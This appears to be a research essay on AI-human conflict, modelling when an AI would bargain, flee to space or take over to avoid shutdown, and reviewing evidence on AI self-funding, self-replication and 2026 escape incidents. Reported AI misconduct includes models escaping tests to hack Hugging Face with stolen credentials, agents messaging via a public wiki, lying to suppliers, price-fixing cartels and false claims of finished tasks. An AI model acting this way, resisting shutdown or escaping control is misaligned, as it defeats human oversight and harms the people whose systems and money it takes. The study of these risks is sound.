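Matthew Barnett, who works at the AI training company Mechanize, makes an economic argument, which is set out in a comment under *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*. Many social scientists think that war usually costs more than trade when both sides are rational, well informed and able to negotiate. This is true whatever the two sides value. In simple economic models, people trade even though they are assumed to care nothing for each other's goals. So an AI wouldn't have to share human values to prefer a deal.

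Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, examines this argument in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* using a model that the political scientist James Fearon published in 1995. He accepts the model but thinks its conditions for peace would probably not be met. According to a post introducing the paper, *Will AI and humanity go to war*, an online exchange between Barnett and the computer scientist Wei Dai partly inspired the paper.

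### Why a deal usually beats war

In Fearon's model, two rivals can fight for all of a fixed total, set here at 1, or agree to divide it. Suppose an AI would win a war with probability 0.6, and that whoever wins, the AI would lose 0.1 from the fighting and people would lose 0.2. Fighting is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the AI and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to people. The AI would prefer any share above 0.5 to war, and people would prefer any share above 0.2, so both would be better off with any division that gives the AI between 0.5 and 0.8.

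The width of this range, 0.3, is the combined cost of the war. If war costs anything, there is some deal that both sides prefer to fighting, even when one side is much stronger. *Freeing Thucydides* makes the same point about countries, arguing that one almost certain to win would still rather have a settlement that reflects its advantage.

Goldstein uses a version in which war destroys a fraction *d* of the total and the winner takes the rest. If the AI wins with probability *p*, it wants a share of at least *p*(1 − *d*), and people will let it have up to 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). With *p* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.3, the range runs from 0.42 to 0.72. (The paper prints the upper limit as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which is actually the smallest share people would accept for themselves.)

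### Disagreement about who would win

The calculation assumes that both sides agree on the odds. Suppose instead that the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.9, while people put it at 0.5. With the same costs as before, the AI won't accept less than 0.8. People expect 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 from a war, so they won't let the AI have more than 0.7, and no deal satisfies both. This happens whenever the gap between the two estimates, here 0.4, is larger than the total cost of war.

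Goldstein gives several reasons to expect large gaps. There is no earlier war of this kind to learn from. A benchmark score doesn't translate into a chance of victory, and AI systems often behave unpredictably in new situations. Biological and chemical weapons might not harm an AI, and much of the fighting could happen on computer networks, too fast for people to follow.

This uncertainty wouldn't matter much if both sides were equally unsure, but an AI and a government might draw very different conclusions from the same facts. Goldstein also expects some leaders to assume that AI will always be a docile tool, which would give them no reason to bargain with it.

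An AI could try to correct them by showing what it can do, but it might lose its advantage by revealing it. If it revealed a flaw in military software, people would fix the flaw. If it only claimed to know of one, they might think it was bluffing, since both sides gain by looking stronger than they are. A misaligned AI that is still inside its developer's data centre has an even more basic problem, because the developer might shut it down as soon as it admitted to being misaligned. *Agenda*, a proposal for research on trading with partly misaligned AIs, asks how an AI could make that admission without being shut down, and calls for ways to negotiate securely so that neither side can take the information and then back out.

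### Promises that a stronger AI would break

Even if both sides know the odds, a deal can fail because the odds will change. Suppose people and an AI divide a total of 1 this year and another 1 next year, and the winner of a war this year gets both. The costs of war are the same as before. The AI has a 0.2 chance of winning now but will have a 0.9 chance next year.

If people attack now, they can expect 2 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4. If they keep the peace, the AI can offer them at most the whole total of 1 this year. Next year a war would be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to the AI, so it will leave them at most 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to them, so they attack.

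Both sides would be better off if the AI could commit to giving people 0.75 each year. People would get 1.5 instead of 1.4, and the AI would get 0.5, more than the 2 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3 it could expect from a war now. But next year the AI would have a strong incentive to break this commitment. An AI that expects the attack also has a reason to strike first, despite its poor odds.

If the AI's chance rose only from 0.2 to 0.4, people could keep up to 0.7 next year and peace could be worth as much as 1.7 to them, leaving plenty of room for a deal. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon showing that rational rivals can often bargain their way through a gradual shift in power. But AI might not change gradually. Models improve fairly steadily with more data and computing power, but particular abilities can appear suddenly, and AI that improves AI could speed up progress. Goldstein compares the situation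 to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, meant to stop Iraq from getting a weapon that would change the balance of power.

Some of the things the two sides most want to bargain over would change the balance of power between them. An AI that accepts an off switch becomes weaker in every later negotiation. If people let an AI improve itself a little, it becomes a little stronger and can then ask for more.

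An AI might bind its later self in ways that people can't. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AIs might make credible commitments to one another that humans can't make. That would help with the problem above only if people could check the commitment, and at present they can't read an AI's intentions from its weights. Such commitments might help AIs make deals with each other much sooner than with people.

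Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies often hold back from certain acts because each side sees a line, such as a national border, the shore of an island, or the difference between soldiers and civilians, and expects the other to respect it. These lines work partly because both sides have something similar to lose. An AI may have no civilians or cities of its own, and its data centres may stand inside human cities.

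Several of Goldstein's remedies are meant to create the missing similarities. People could give AIs a territory, such as Antarctica, so that the two sides had a border to respect. They could also publish a list pairing each human city with a computing cluster they would destroy if AIs destroyed that city, an idea borrowed from the physicist Leo Szilard's work on nuclear weapons. Other remedies address the causes of the war. Better tests of what AI can do would reduce disagreement about each side's odds of winning, and limits on how fast AI improves would make its promises easier to believe. These limits look more practical than an AI state in Antarctica, and they would be useful even if no AI wanted a war.

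### When taking over pays

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) compares two choices for an AI, cooperating with people or taking over, and leaves out bargaining. The AI earns a reward of 1 for every time step it runs. Later rewards count for less, as in the power-seeking theorems: each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor, γ. If the AI cooperates, people shut it down with probability *p* at each step. Taking over subtracts a one-off amount, *C*, from its total reward, but the takeover always succeeds and people can never shut the AI down afterwards.

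A cooperative AI survives each step with probability 1 − *p*, so the value of cooperating is

1 / (1 − γ(1 − *p*))

An AI that takes over gives up the current step's reward and then collects its reward forever, so the value of taking over is

γ / (1 − γ) − *C*

Saklakov works through a case with γ = 0.99 and *p* = 0.01. Before subtracting its cost, taking over is worth 0.99 / 0.01 = 99. Cooperating is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = 50.25. The difference is 48.75, so the AI would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to remove a 1% risk of shutdown at each step.

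| Discount factor | Chance of shutdown per step | Highest cost at which taking over pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 8.0 |
| 0.90 | 10% | 3.74 |
| 0.50 | 50% | none: cooperating is better even if takeover is free |

Whether a discount factor of 0.99 makes an AI very patient depends on the length of a step. If a step is a day, the AI values a reward ten weeks away about half as much as one today, and a reward a year away about a fortieth as much.

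Saklakov then lets people respond, either by trusting the AI or by shutting it down first. If the AI would gain by taking over, it will attack people who trust it. People who understand this will try to shut it down. The AI expects that, so it gains nothing by cooperating. Peace is unstable because each side does better by abandoning it, even though both might prefer it to a fight. If taking over would make the AI worse off, trust and cooperation can last, provided people know this. An AI with no wish to fight could still end up in a conflict if people wrongly suspected it.

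The result depends heavily on the assumption that a takeover always works. If a failed attempt instead ends in shutdown, then in the 0.99 and 0.01 case an AI with a probability *q* of success can expect 99*q* from trying, minus the resources it uses in the attempt. Even if the attempt used no resources, the AI would need at least a 51% chance of success to make it worthwhile. An AI with poor odds would do better to wait, though it might use the time to improve them.

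The model also treats people as a single decision-maker who can't offer the AI anything. As the table shows, people could make a takeover much less attractive by cutting the risk of shutdown from 1% to 0.1%. If they could promise never to shut the AI down, it would lose a step's reward by taking over and gain nothing. But they would then have no way to stop an AI that turned out to be dangerous, and the AI might not believe them anyway. Saklakov prefers to deter a takeover by giving the AI values that make it averse to harming people, but acknowledges that checking an AI's incentives could be extremely hard.

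### Leaving instead of fighting

Potapov replies directly to Saklakov, proposing that an AI could cooperate on Earth while building its own industry in space. Potapov accepts Saklakov's formulas but argues that the values in them would change over time. At first the AI would need Earth's factories for precision parts, specialised tools and spares, so it would lose a lot by attacking the people who supply them. Cooperation would also bring a larger reward than conflict. As more of the AI's computers, power and factories moved off Earth, people would become less able to shut it down. Patience makes an AI more dangerous in Saklakov's model, but here it could be a reason to cooperate, because an early war might wreck a project that would take decades or even a century.

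Potapov doesn't quantify this, but Saklakov's formula can be used to estimate roughly how much the option to leave would reduce an AI's incentive to take over. Suppose the AI faces a 1% risk of shutdown at each of 50 steps and is then out of reach for good. With a discount factor of 0.99, cooperating is worth about 68.5, compared with 50.25 if the risk never ended. The largest loss the AI would accept to take over falls from 48.75 to about 30.5. The prospect of leaving therefore makes a takeover less attractive, but isn't enough by itself to make it unattractive. Potapov's argument still requires that an early fight would cause the AI very large losses. It probably would if the AI depended on millions of people for chips and power, but the losses would be smaller if it already controlled robot factories on Earth.

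Potapov claims only that early violence is less likely to be the AI's best strategy. The AI might still seek power, resist shutdown, or treat people badly once it no longer needed them. Machines working far from Earth would also need to operate with less real-time supervision, so it would be more important to get the machines' goals right beforehand. Potapov hopes for a longer, calmer period in which people can oversee the AI and use its help to make it safer.

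People might not allow that period to last. To them, an AI moving out of reach is a rival whose power is growing, and Goldstein expects people to attack such a rival early. Potapov recognises that neither side may be able to make a believable promise, but suggests that expecting cooperation could itself make people less eager to strike first. This seems rather hopeful, because a government unsure of an AI's intentions would have good reason to stop it from launching spacecraft.

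In Saklakov's model, an AI that nobody can shut down has no further reason to attack, but a real one might still want Earth's metals, factories or land, especially early on, when these would help it build in space faster. Potapov expects Earth to become less important over time because there are far more resources elsewhere.

### Giving AIs legal rights

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose to make peace more valuable by letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Companies already have these rights, although nobody thinks companies are conscious, and the proposal doesn't depend on whether AIs are. At present an AI belongs to its developer, which can delete or retrain it whenever a better model comes along. Salib and Goldstein think that a capable misaligned AI would therefore have little to lose by fighting. They illustrate the situation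 with these payoffs:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | people 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave the AI alone** | people 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

People do better by attacking, whatever the AI does. If the AI is peaceful, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. If the AI attacks, they get 1,000 by attacking back and nothing by staying peaceful. The AI faces the same choice, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if both had stayed peaceful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

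Salib and Goldstein find that a law against deleting AIs would work only for some payoffs. People would have to give up at least 1,000 to make the AI prefer obedience to war, and still keep more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AI alone. They can do both if a successful attack is worth 5,000, for example by giving up 1,500 and keeping 3,500, but not if it is worth 3,999. The AI would also have reason to doubt that people would keep obeying a law that made them give up so much.

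A contract not to go to war wouldn't work either, because the winner could destroy the court meant to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing time, and then keep making deals. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have got by attacking at the start.

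These numbers are only illustrations, but they leave out two important things. The first is impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later trades would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 / 0.001 = 3,000, which is less than attacking is worth. Trading can be worth more only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade.

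The second is what the AI could do after winning. In the model, an attacker takes its 5,000 and then produces nothing more. A self-sufficient AI could go on producing without people. Suppose it could earn 2.9 per round alone and 3 by trading with people. Peace would then earn it only 0.1 more per round, so it would take 50,000 rounds, not 1,667, to make up for the 5,000 it gave up by not attacking. Trade protects people to the extent that they add something the AI can't easily get without them.

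Salib and Goldstein think people could keep doing valuable work for a long time, even if AI became better than them at everything. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour may pay an accountant $300 to do a tax return that the lawyer could finish in half an hour, because that half hour is worth $500. In the same way, an AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, so that it could use its chips for something more valuable. This works only if people don't use up whatever the AI is short of. People need energy, for example, so an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and, in Salib and Goldstein's words, "let humans starve in the dark".

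Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade encourages peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence. In an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the groups in these studies were roughly equal in ability, and none of them could copy themselves or double their strength in a few months, as an AI might.

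The proposal makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. Even when the trades are valuable enough, a side that expects the other to attack still does better by attacking than by waiting. Another advantage of the proposal is that an AI with property has something to lose, so courts could fine it for fraud or violence. An AI that already expects deletion has little reason to fear punishment.

Owning property could also help a misaligned AI buy the computers and factories it would need for a takeover. Salib and Goldstein think the incentives for peace would outweigh this risk. They would still deny AIs the right to improve themselves, copy themselves without oversight, or have broad privacy, because any of these could quickly upset the balance of power or hide that it had changed. These limits seem essential to the proposal, but a misaligned AI would badly want the freedoms they restrict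 and might use its new wealth to lobby for them.

### What people would be left with

A settlement can be better than war for both sides and still be terrible for one of them. In Fearon's model, the worst deal people would accept gives them only what they could expect from fighting. Suppose an AI would have a 99% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose the equivalent of 1% of the total by fighting. War is then worth 98% of the total to the AI and nothing to people. Any deal that gives people between 0 and 2% is better than war for both sides, and the model doesn't determine where in that range the deal would fall.

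People could improve their position by increasing what the AI would lose in a war. If it expected to lose 0.1 instead of 0.01, it would be willing to leave them up to 11%. Salib and Goldstein mention one way to do this, an automatic system that would destroy resources the AI wanted if it took over. Such a system might go off by accident, and the AI would have a strong reason to disable it before negotiating.

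Whether 2% would be enough depends on what the total includes. Barnett's side of the argument is that people could be well off with a tiny share of a far larger economy. One ten-thousandth of the Sun's output, for example, is about 200,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. But an AI couldn't hand over that energy until it had built the equipment to collect it, and until then people would need a large share of Earth. Housing everyone as densely as in Bangladesh would take about 4% of the world's land, and farming now uses around a third of it. Earth's resources would also be most valuable to the AI during this period, because a small delay at the start could make it lose a great deal later.

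An AI might need the cooperation of only one government or a few companies, and could offer them a lot while leaving other people with very little. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, for example, most governments don't know about the bargain over space. Barnett's argument is a good reason to doubt that different goals must lead to war, but a much weaker reason to build a misaligned AI sooner, because people would have more bargaining power while they could still refuse to build it.

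## Evidence that an AI could pay for itself and keep running

Researchers have already tested some of the first steps an escaped AI would have to take by giving AI systems freelance jobs, shops to run, start-up money and servers to copy themselves to. The results are good evidence of AI's abilities, but in nearly all these tests a person told the AI to make money or copy itself, so they are weak evidence of what it would choose to do.

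### Freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much paid online work AI can do by itself. It uses 240 finished projects, most of them bought from freelancers, along with the brief and files for each. The projects include 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some much larger ones raise the means to 28.9 hours and $633. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and trained people judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

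In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By mid-2026 the best score was 15.8%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the early gain came from better working conditions. The Center for AI Safety gave each agent in its 2026 tests up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise its drafts. A rogue AI could arrange most of this for itself, so the better conditions are only a weak reason to discount the scores.

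The scores allow a rough estimate of whether such work would be profitable. The Center let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. If it spent all of that and clients paid the average price of $633 for each of the 15.8% of projects it got right, it would take in an average of $100 per attempt and lose $50. With a success rate of 41.3% and the same spending, it would take in $261, for a profit of $111. The break-even success rate is 150/633, or about 24%, which the best model passed some time between the summer and November.

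On a typical $200 project, though, even a 41.3% success rate would bring in only $83 on average, so the AI would have to pick larger jobs. This might work, because the Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. An AI running on stolen weights would also pay only for the computers, not the developer's profit margin, but it would still face the falling prices described earlier.

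The index leaves out some of the hardest parts of freelancing. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required interacting with people, and the agents didn't have to find clients, win their trust or collect payment. An AI with no name or work history might struggle with all three.

The AI would also need to judge whether its work was good enough, because clients stop hiring a freelancer who keeps sending bad work. AI still seems poor at this. The Center built an AI judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models' work. The judge then accepted about 18% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges had accepted only 6%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom and submitted that instead of a render of its own crude 3D model. A judge could catch this only by opening the 3D model in the right program, which is the kind of task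 that is still difficult for agents.

### Running a business

Andon Labs, a startup that puts AI agents in charge of real businesses, has tested some of what the index leaves out. According to its *Safety Report August 2025*, none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in to help. The agents planned badly over long periods and often prioritized pleasing customers over making money.

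Andon Labs' best-known project is a vending business in Anthropic's offices. It started badly, but Anthropic later reported that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared after changes such as giving the agent software to keep track of customers. The business was still easy to exploit. Wall Street Journal reporters talked one of the vending agents into giving away its entire stock (Slashdot, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026). By June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson thought the office machine was doing about as well as people could (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, 2026).

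Larger AI-run businesses have done worse. In 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco. By September $60,000 was left, and sales fell far short of the cost of running the AI. Luna once ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale, and its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days (80,000 Hours, *Landmark new METR report*, 2026). Human clerks do the physical work, and one said it was almost like running the shop alone, alongside "an AI that has a checklist".

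A café in Stockholm has had similar trouble under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. In about its first month, the café took in $5,700 and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Mona set up the electricity and internet, advertised for staff, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs thinks Mona forgot old orders once they no longer fitted in the text it could consider at one time. In November the café was still unprofitable. It had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days the AI cost at least as much to run as the café took in (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*).

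It is hard to know how much of this is the AI's fault, because many new shops and cafés lose money and there is no similar human-run shop to compare these with. But the gloves and the staff rota are clearly the agents' mistakes. They suggest that AI can handle most of the separate tasks in a small business but can't keep the whole business in order for months.

An escaped AI would probably avoid rent and wages by working online. In the closest trial to this, testers gave Claude Opus 4.7 internet access, $5,000 and four days to make as much money as possible. It made no money in any of its four runs, according to 80,000 Hours. Plenty of people would also fail to start a business in four days, and newer models are considerably better. Still, if a copy costs $2 an hour to run, as in the earlier illustration, it has to earn $192 in four days to cover that cost.

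All of these agents also had legal help. Andon Labs signed the lease for the San Francisco shop, and Lichtenberg notes that the company is the workers' legal employer.

### Making money by dishonest means

Simulated businesses are cheaper to run than cafés, and they let researchers see which methods a model picks when it has a year to make money. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent runs a vending business for a simulated year and must deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The agent's score is the money it has at the end.

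Some of the methods AIs use to make money are dishonest. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes Fable 5 lying to a supplier about having a cheaper offer and planning to make a competitor depend on it for stock. When it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose fixing prices. In a different set of simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. The testers gave it the goal of making money but did not suggest the lies or cartels. This is some evidence that a profit-seeking AI would break rules without being told to, though a model may behave differently if it suspects that the business isn't real.

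In the best-documented real thefts involving AI, people chose the crime and used AI to carry out much of it. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and had threatened to publish it. Claude helped to break in, decided which data to take, studied the victims' finances to work out how much to ask for, and drafted the demands, some for more than $500,000. The AI let one person do the work of a team, but that person started and directed the scheme, and the AI did not keep the proceeds.

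A study that Anthropic published in December 2025 came closer to measuring whether an AI could support itself by theft. The researchers tested AI agents on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, using simulated copies of the blockchains so that nobody lost money. The agents wrote attacks worth $4.6 million against contracts that real thieves had robbed after the models' training data ended.

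Those contracts had known flaws, which made the task easier. The researchers then gave agents 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. The agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. With GPT-5, one of the models, the whole search cost $3,476, leaving a surplus of $218, or about 6%. If computing had cost half as much, the two flaws would have been worth more than twice the cost of the search.

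Models have become much better at this kind of work since then. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers to approved security teams, scored 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws, up from 78.3% for the previous version. This ability would help an AI steal, but the owners of valuable software can run the same searches first. A rogue AI might do best against people who are slow to fix their systems. Ortutay (2026) notes in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to fix software and build defences.

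### Copying itself

Money helps an escaped AI only if the AI can use it to keep running. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* tested four abilities this would require: obtaining its own weights, getting them running on new computers, acquiring money or compute, and keeping access to those computers without coming back under human control. In some of the 20 families of tasks, a model had to open a cloud-computing account or send a bitcoin payment. In another, it had to start a copy of itself that could then start a further copy. The tests ran in a closed environment with imitations of outside services, and the researchers told the models what to do.

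*RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues) found that the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when only the hardest versions were used. These scores measure the chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, so a model that succeeds only 7% of the time would reach 50% if each try is independent. That success rate may be good enough for opening an account, where a failed attempt does little harm, but it would be a poor one for taking weights out of a guarded data centre, where the first failure might alert the staff.

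The models were good at using cloud providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency, and they had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. They could copy weights out past simple security, but more realistic defences usually stopped them. They also struggled to set up copies that would keep running reliably. All of them failed an identity check of the kind banks use, although the AI Security Institute expected better image generation to change this soon.

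Some failures may have had little to do with ability. A few models claimed to have finished tasks they had never started. Others noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue, or skipped the parts that seemed unethical. An AI determined to copy itself might therefore do better than these models did.

However, a model could pass every test and still fail to replicate in practice. The institute designed RepliBench mainly to show when a model *can't* replicate, since one that fails at a necessary part will probably fail at the whole. Passing all the parts is weaker evidence, because the chances of failing at each step add up. A model with a 90% chance of success at each of 20 consecutive steps would complete them all only about 12% of the time.

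In December 2025 the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put success on its self-replication tests at about 60%, up from 5% two years earlier. In the 2025 Chinese study mentioned earlier, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, 11 of 32 AI systems started a separate working copy of themselves. One of the successful models was small enough to run on a personal computer. The researchers had told the systems to copy themselves and had left the weights within easy reach, so the study shows that copying is fairly easy when the weights are unguarded.

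Size is a bigger obstacle for the best models. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that a model appearing around the world faster than people could shut it down was "completely unrealistic", because today's most capable models need massive data centres to run. This important limit applies more to a large population of copies than to a single one. A developer needs a data centre because it serves millions of users at once. The largest openly available models of 2025 could run on one or two servers with eight AI chips each, which anyone could rent for a few tens of dollars an hour. A rogue AI that wanted 10,000 copies would find it much harder to get enough chips without attracting attention. It could use a smaller model instead, but that model would be worse at earning money and staying hidden.

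### The incidents of 2026

In the tests described so far, someone had set up the opportunity. But in July 2026 OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and onto the internet, where they used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called the episode "unprecedented" and also disclosed a separate case in which its agents had used a public wiki to exchange messages. Anthropic has disclosed incidents in which its models entered outside systems.

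Experts disagree about what these events show. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the test environments had extremely lax security. Misra thinks the agents communicated because training had rewarded them for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, blamed negligence for the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more worried about the future and wrote in September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months.

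Misra and Guerrero-Saade are probably right that the agents were working on tasks people had given them. But this is less reassuring than it sounds, because an AI can seek resources to complete an ordinary task. 80,000 Hours gives a small example. A tester told Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a problem using another AI model and gave it an account to pay for that model, but the account had no credit left. Opus 4.6 noted that the test would check only its answers, so it searched the internet for a free model and used that instead. Nobody had asked it to find more compute, but it needed some to finish the task.

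Whether an AI is carrying out a task or pursuing its own aim matters more for what it does afterwards. An agent that breaks into a server to pass a test has no obvious reason to stay there once the test is over. To remain rogue, it would need a goal that continued after the test, such as gaining power or surviving. A person could also supply such a goal by accident, because an ordinary instruction like "Make as much money as possible" has no end point.

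The agents in these incidents also didn't replicate themselves, since an agent that breaks into another company's computer normally doesn't copy its weights there. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, told Ortutay that an AI could arrange with a cloud provider to run on outside hardware. It could either pay its own bill or hide its costs in the bill of a customer who didn't know it was there. The developer would then be unable to "unplug" it, but the AI would first have to get hold of its weights.

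In a 2026 study of four AI companies, METR concluded that models could start small unauthorised deployments there but would make too many mistakes to keep them hidden for long.

### From separate steps to a population

Some of the steps have happened outside tests. AI agents have entered other companies' systems without anyone telling them to, and have done much of the work of extortion under a person's direction. An AI also runs a vending business about as well as people would, although a company holds the contracts and most of the customers are that company's friends.

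For most of the other steps, the evidence comes only from tests. Models have done freelance projects well enough that they might make a profit, found flaws worth slightly more than it cost to search for them, opened cloud accounts, and copied weights past weak security. In each case the researchers supplied something that a rogue AI would have to get for itself, such as a client, a bank account or an unguarded file.

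No publicly known AI has taken its own weights from a leading developer and then paid for its own computers for months. No one has found a population of AIs that funds itself and grows, either. A few copies on rented servers could go unnoticed, so the lack of known cases doesn't prove that none exist. A population of the size METR described in 2024 would be much harder to miss, because it would need a very large income and a lot of chips.

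People might help an AI solve the remaining problems. Black and colleagues thought models might soon be able to replicate if they improved at the tasks they still failed, or if they had human help. A human partner could supply the legal identity and the bank account. The first AI to cover its own costs may therefore start out running a business for a human owner, who might not notice or might not object when it no longer needed instructions.

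## How fast automated industry could grow

An AI that can pay for its own computers would still need many factories to rival a country's industry. How long it would take to get them depends on how quickly automated factories and robots can build more factories and robots. The rapid growth that results from this process is called an industrial explosion. Researchers usually describe its speed by a doubling time, which is how long the stock of robots or factories takes to double.

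Automated industry is not yet growing nearly as fast as in most of the estimates below. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the number of industrial robots at work rose by 9% in 2025. At that rate, the number doubles about every eight years. Most of the estimates are much faster because they assume that AI could operate robots well enough to replace human workers. Growth would then no longer be limited by the human workforce, which cannot double in a year.

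### People first, then robots

Davidson and Hadshar expect production to rise before robots can do much. An AI could use phones or other sensors to watch people work and tell them how to do it better. The best workers in a firm produce up to twice as much as the average worker, so this coaching might double output. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, so better planning might triple it. Office workers who lost their jobs to AI might also take manual jobs, which could double the physical workforce. Together, these changes would increase output twelvefold (2 × 3 × 2), which Davidson and Hadshar round down to tenfold. In a forum version of their note, they say this could happen within a few years.

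The tenfold figure looks too high. The best firms are productive partly because they hire good workers and own good machines, so the factors overlap. Ten times the output would also need far more steel, electricity and machinery, which coaching can't supply. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, uses government data showing that a very good American plant makes about 50% more than an average one from the same inputs. He thinks AI management could close only about a third of the productivity gap between good and bad plants.

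For the next stage, when robots do the physical work, Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The note prints both figures in billions, apparently by mistake.) If all that value went into new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Robots could run the plants day and night, and AI might manage them two to four times as well, so the researchers shorten the estimate to a year or less.

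Their other method is to estimate how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and did twice as much per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes that somebody already owns the robot factory. Doubling the number of robots would mean building new factories quickly, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. AI would also replace the designers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price, which lowers the estimate to about a year.

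Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note, and their appendix gives a more cautious final estimate of a few years for the early doublings. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all had periods of similar growth, when their numbers doubled about every two years.

### How fast equipment can reproduce itself

Dividing all equipment by all output ignores that a steelworks can't make a robot without many other industries. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts, does the calculation for 398 American industries. It starts from input-output tables, in which the government records what each industry buys from the others. Binder adds figures on how much equipment each industry has and how fast that equipment wears out.

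Suppose a simplified economy has one industry, in which every $100 of equipment produces $90 of goods a year. Making these goods uses up $25 of materials, and another $9 replaces worn-out equipment. The remaining $56 becomes new equipment, so the stock of equipment grows at a rate of 0.56 a year. If new equipment starts work immediately, the doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by this rate, which is 0.693 / 0.56 = 1.24 years, or about 15 months.

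With many industries, the condition becomes

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* lists the yearly output of each industry. *Ax* is what the industries use up in production, *Dx* replaces worn-out equipment, and *B* gives the equipment each industry needs per unit of output. Growing at rate *g* takes *gBx* of new equipment a year. Nothing is left over for people to consume. John von Neumann showed how to find the largest possible *g* and the mix of industries that achieves it. In the fastest-growing version of the American economy, machinery's share of output is 16 times what it is now, and construction's share is four times what it is now.

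Binder assumes that $30,000 robots and rented computing power replace human workers, but that production methods otherwise stay as they are today. If plants run for as many hours as they do now, the maximum growth rate is 0.56 a year, the same as in the example above. If the robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time lengthens to about 25 months. Even a large error in the price of a robot has a proportionally smaller effect on the doubling time, because a growing economy mostly has to build factories, machinery and power stations.

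The table below converts his rates into doubling times in months. Each row adds a further obstacle to those above it.

| | Plants run as now | Plants run day and night, with stops for maintenance | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computers replace workers | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and energy cost more | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| New equipment takes time to build and deliver | 18 | 14 | 9 |
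| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

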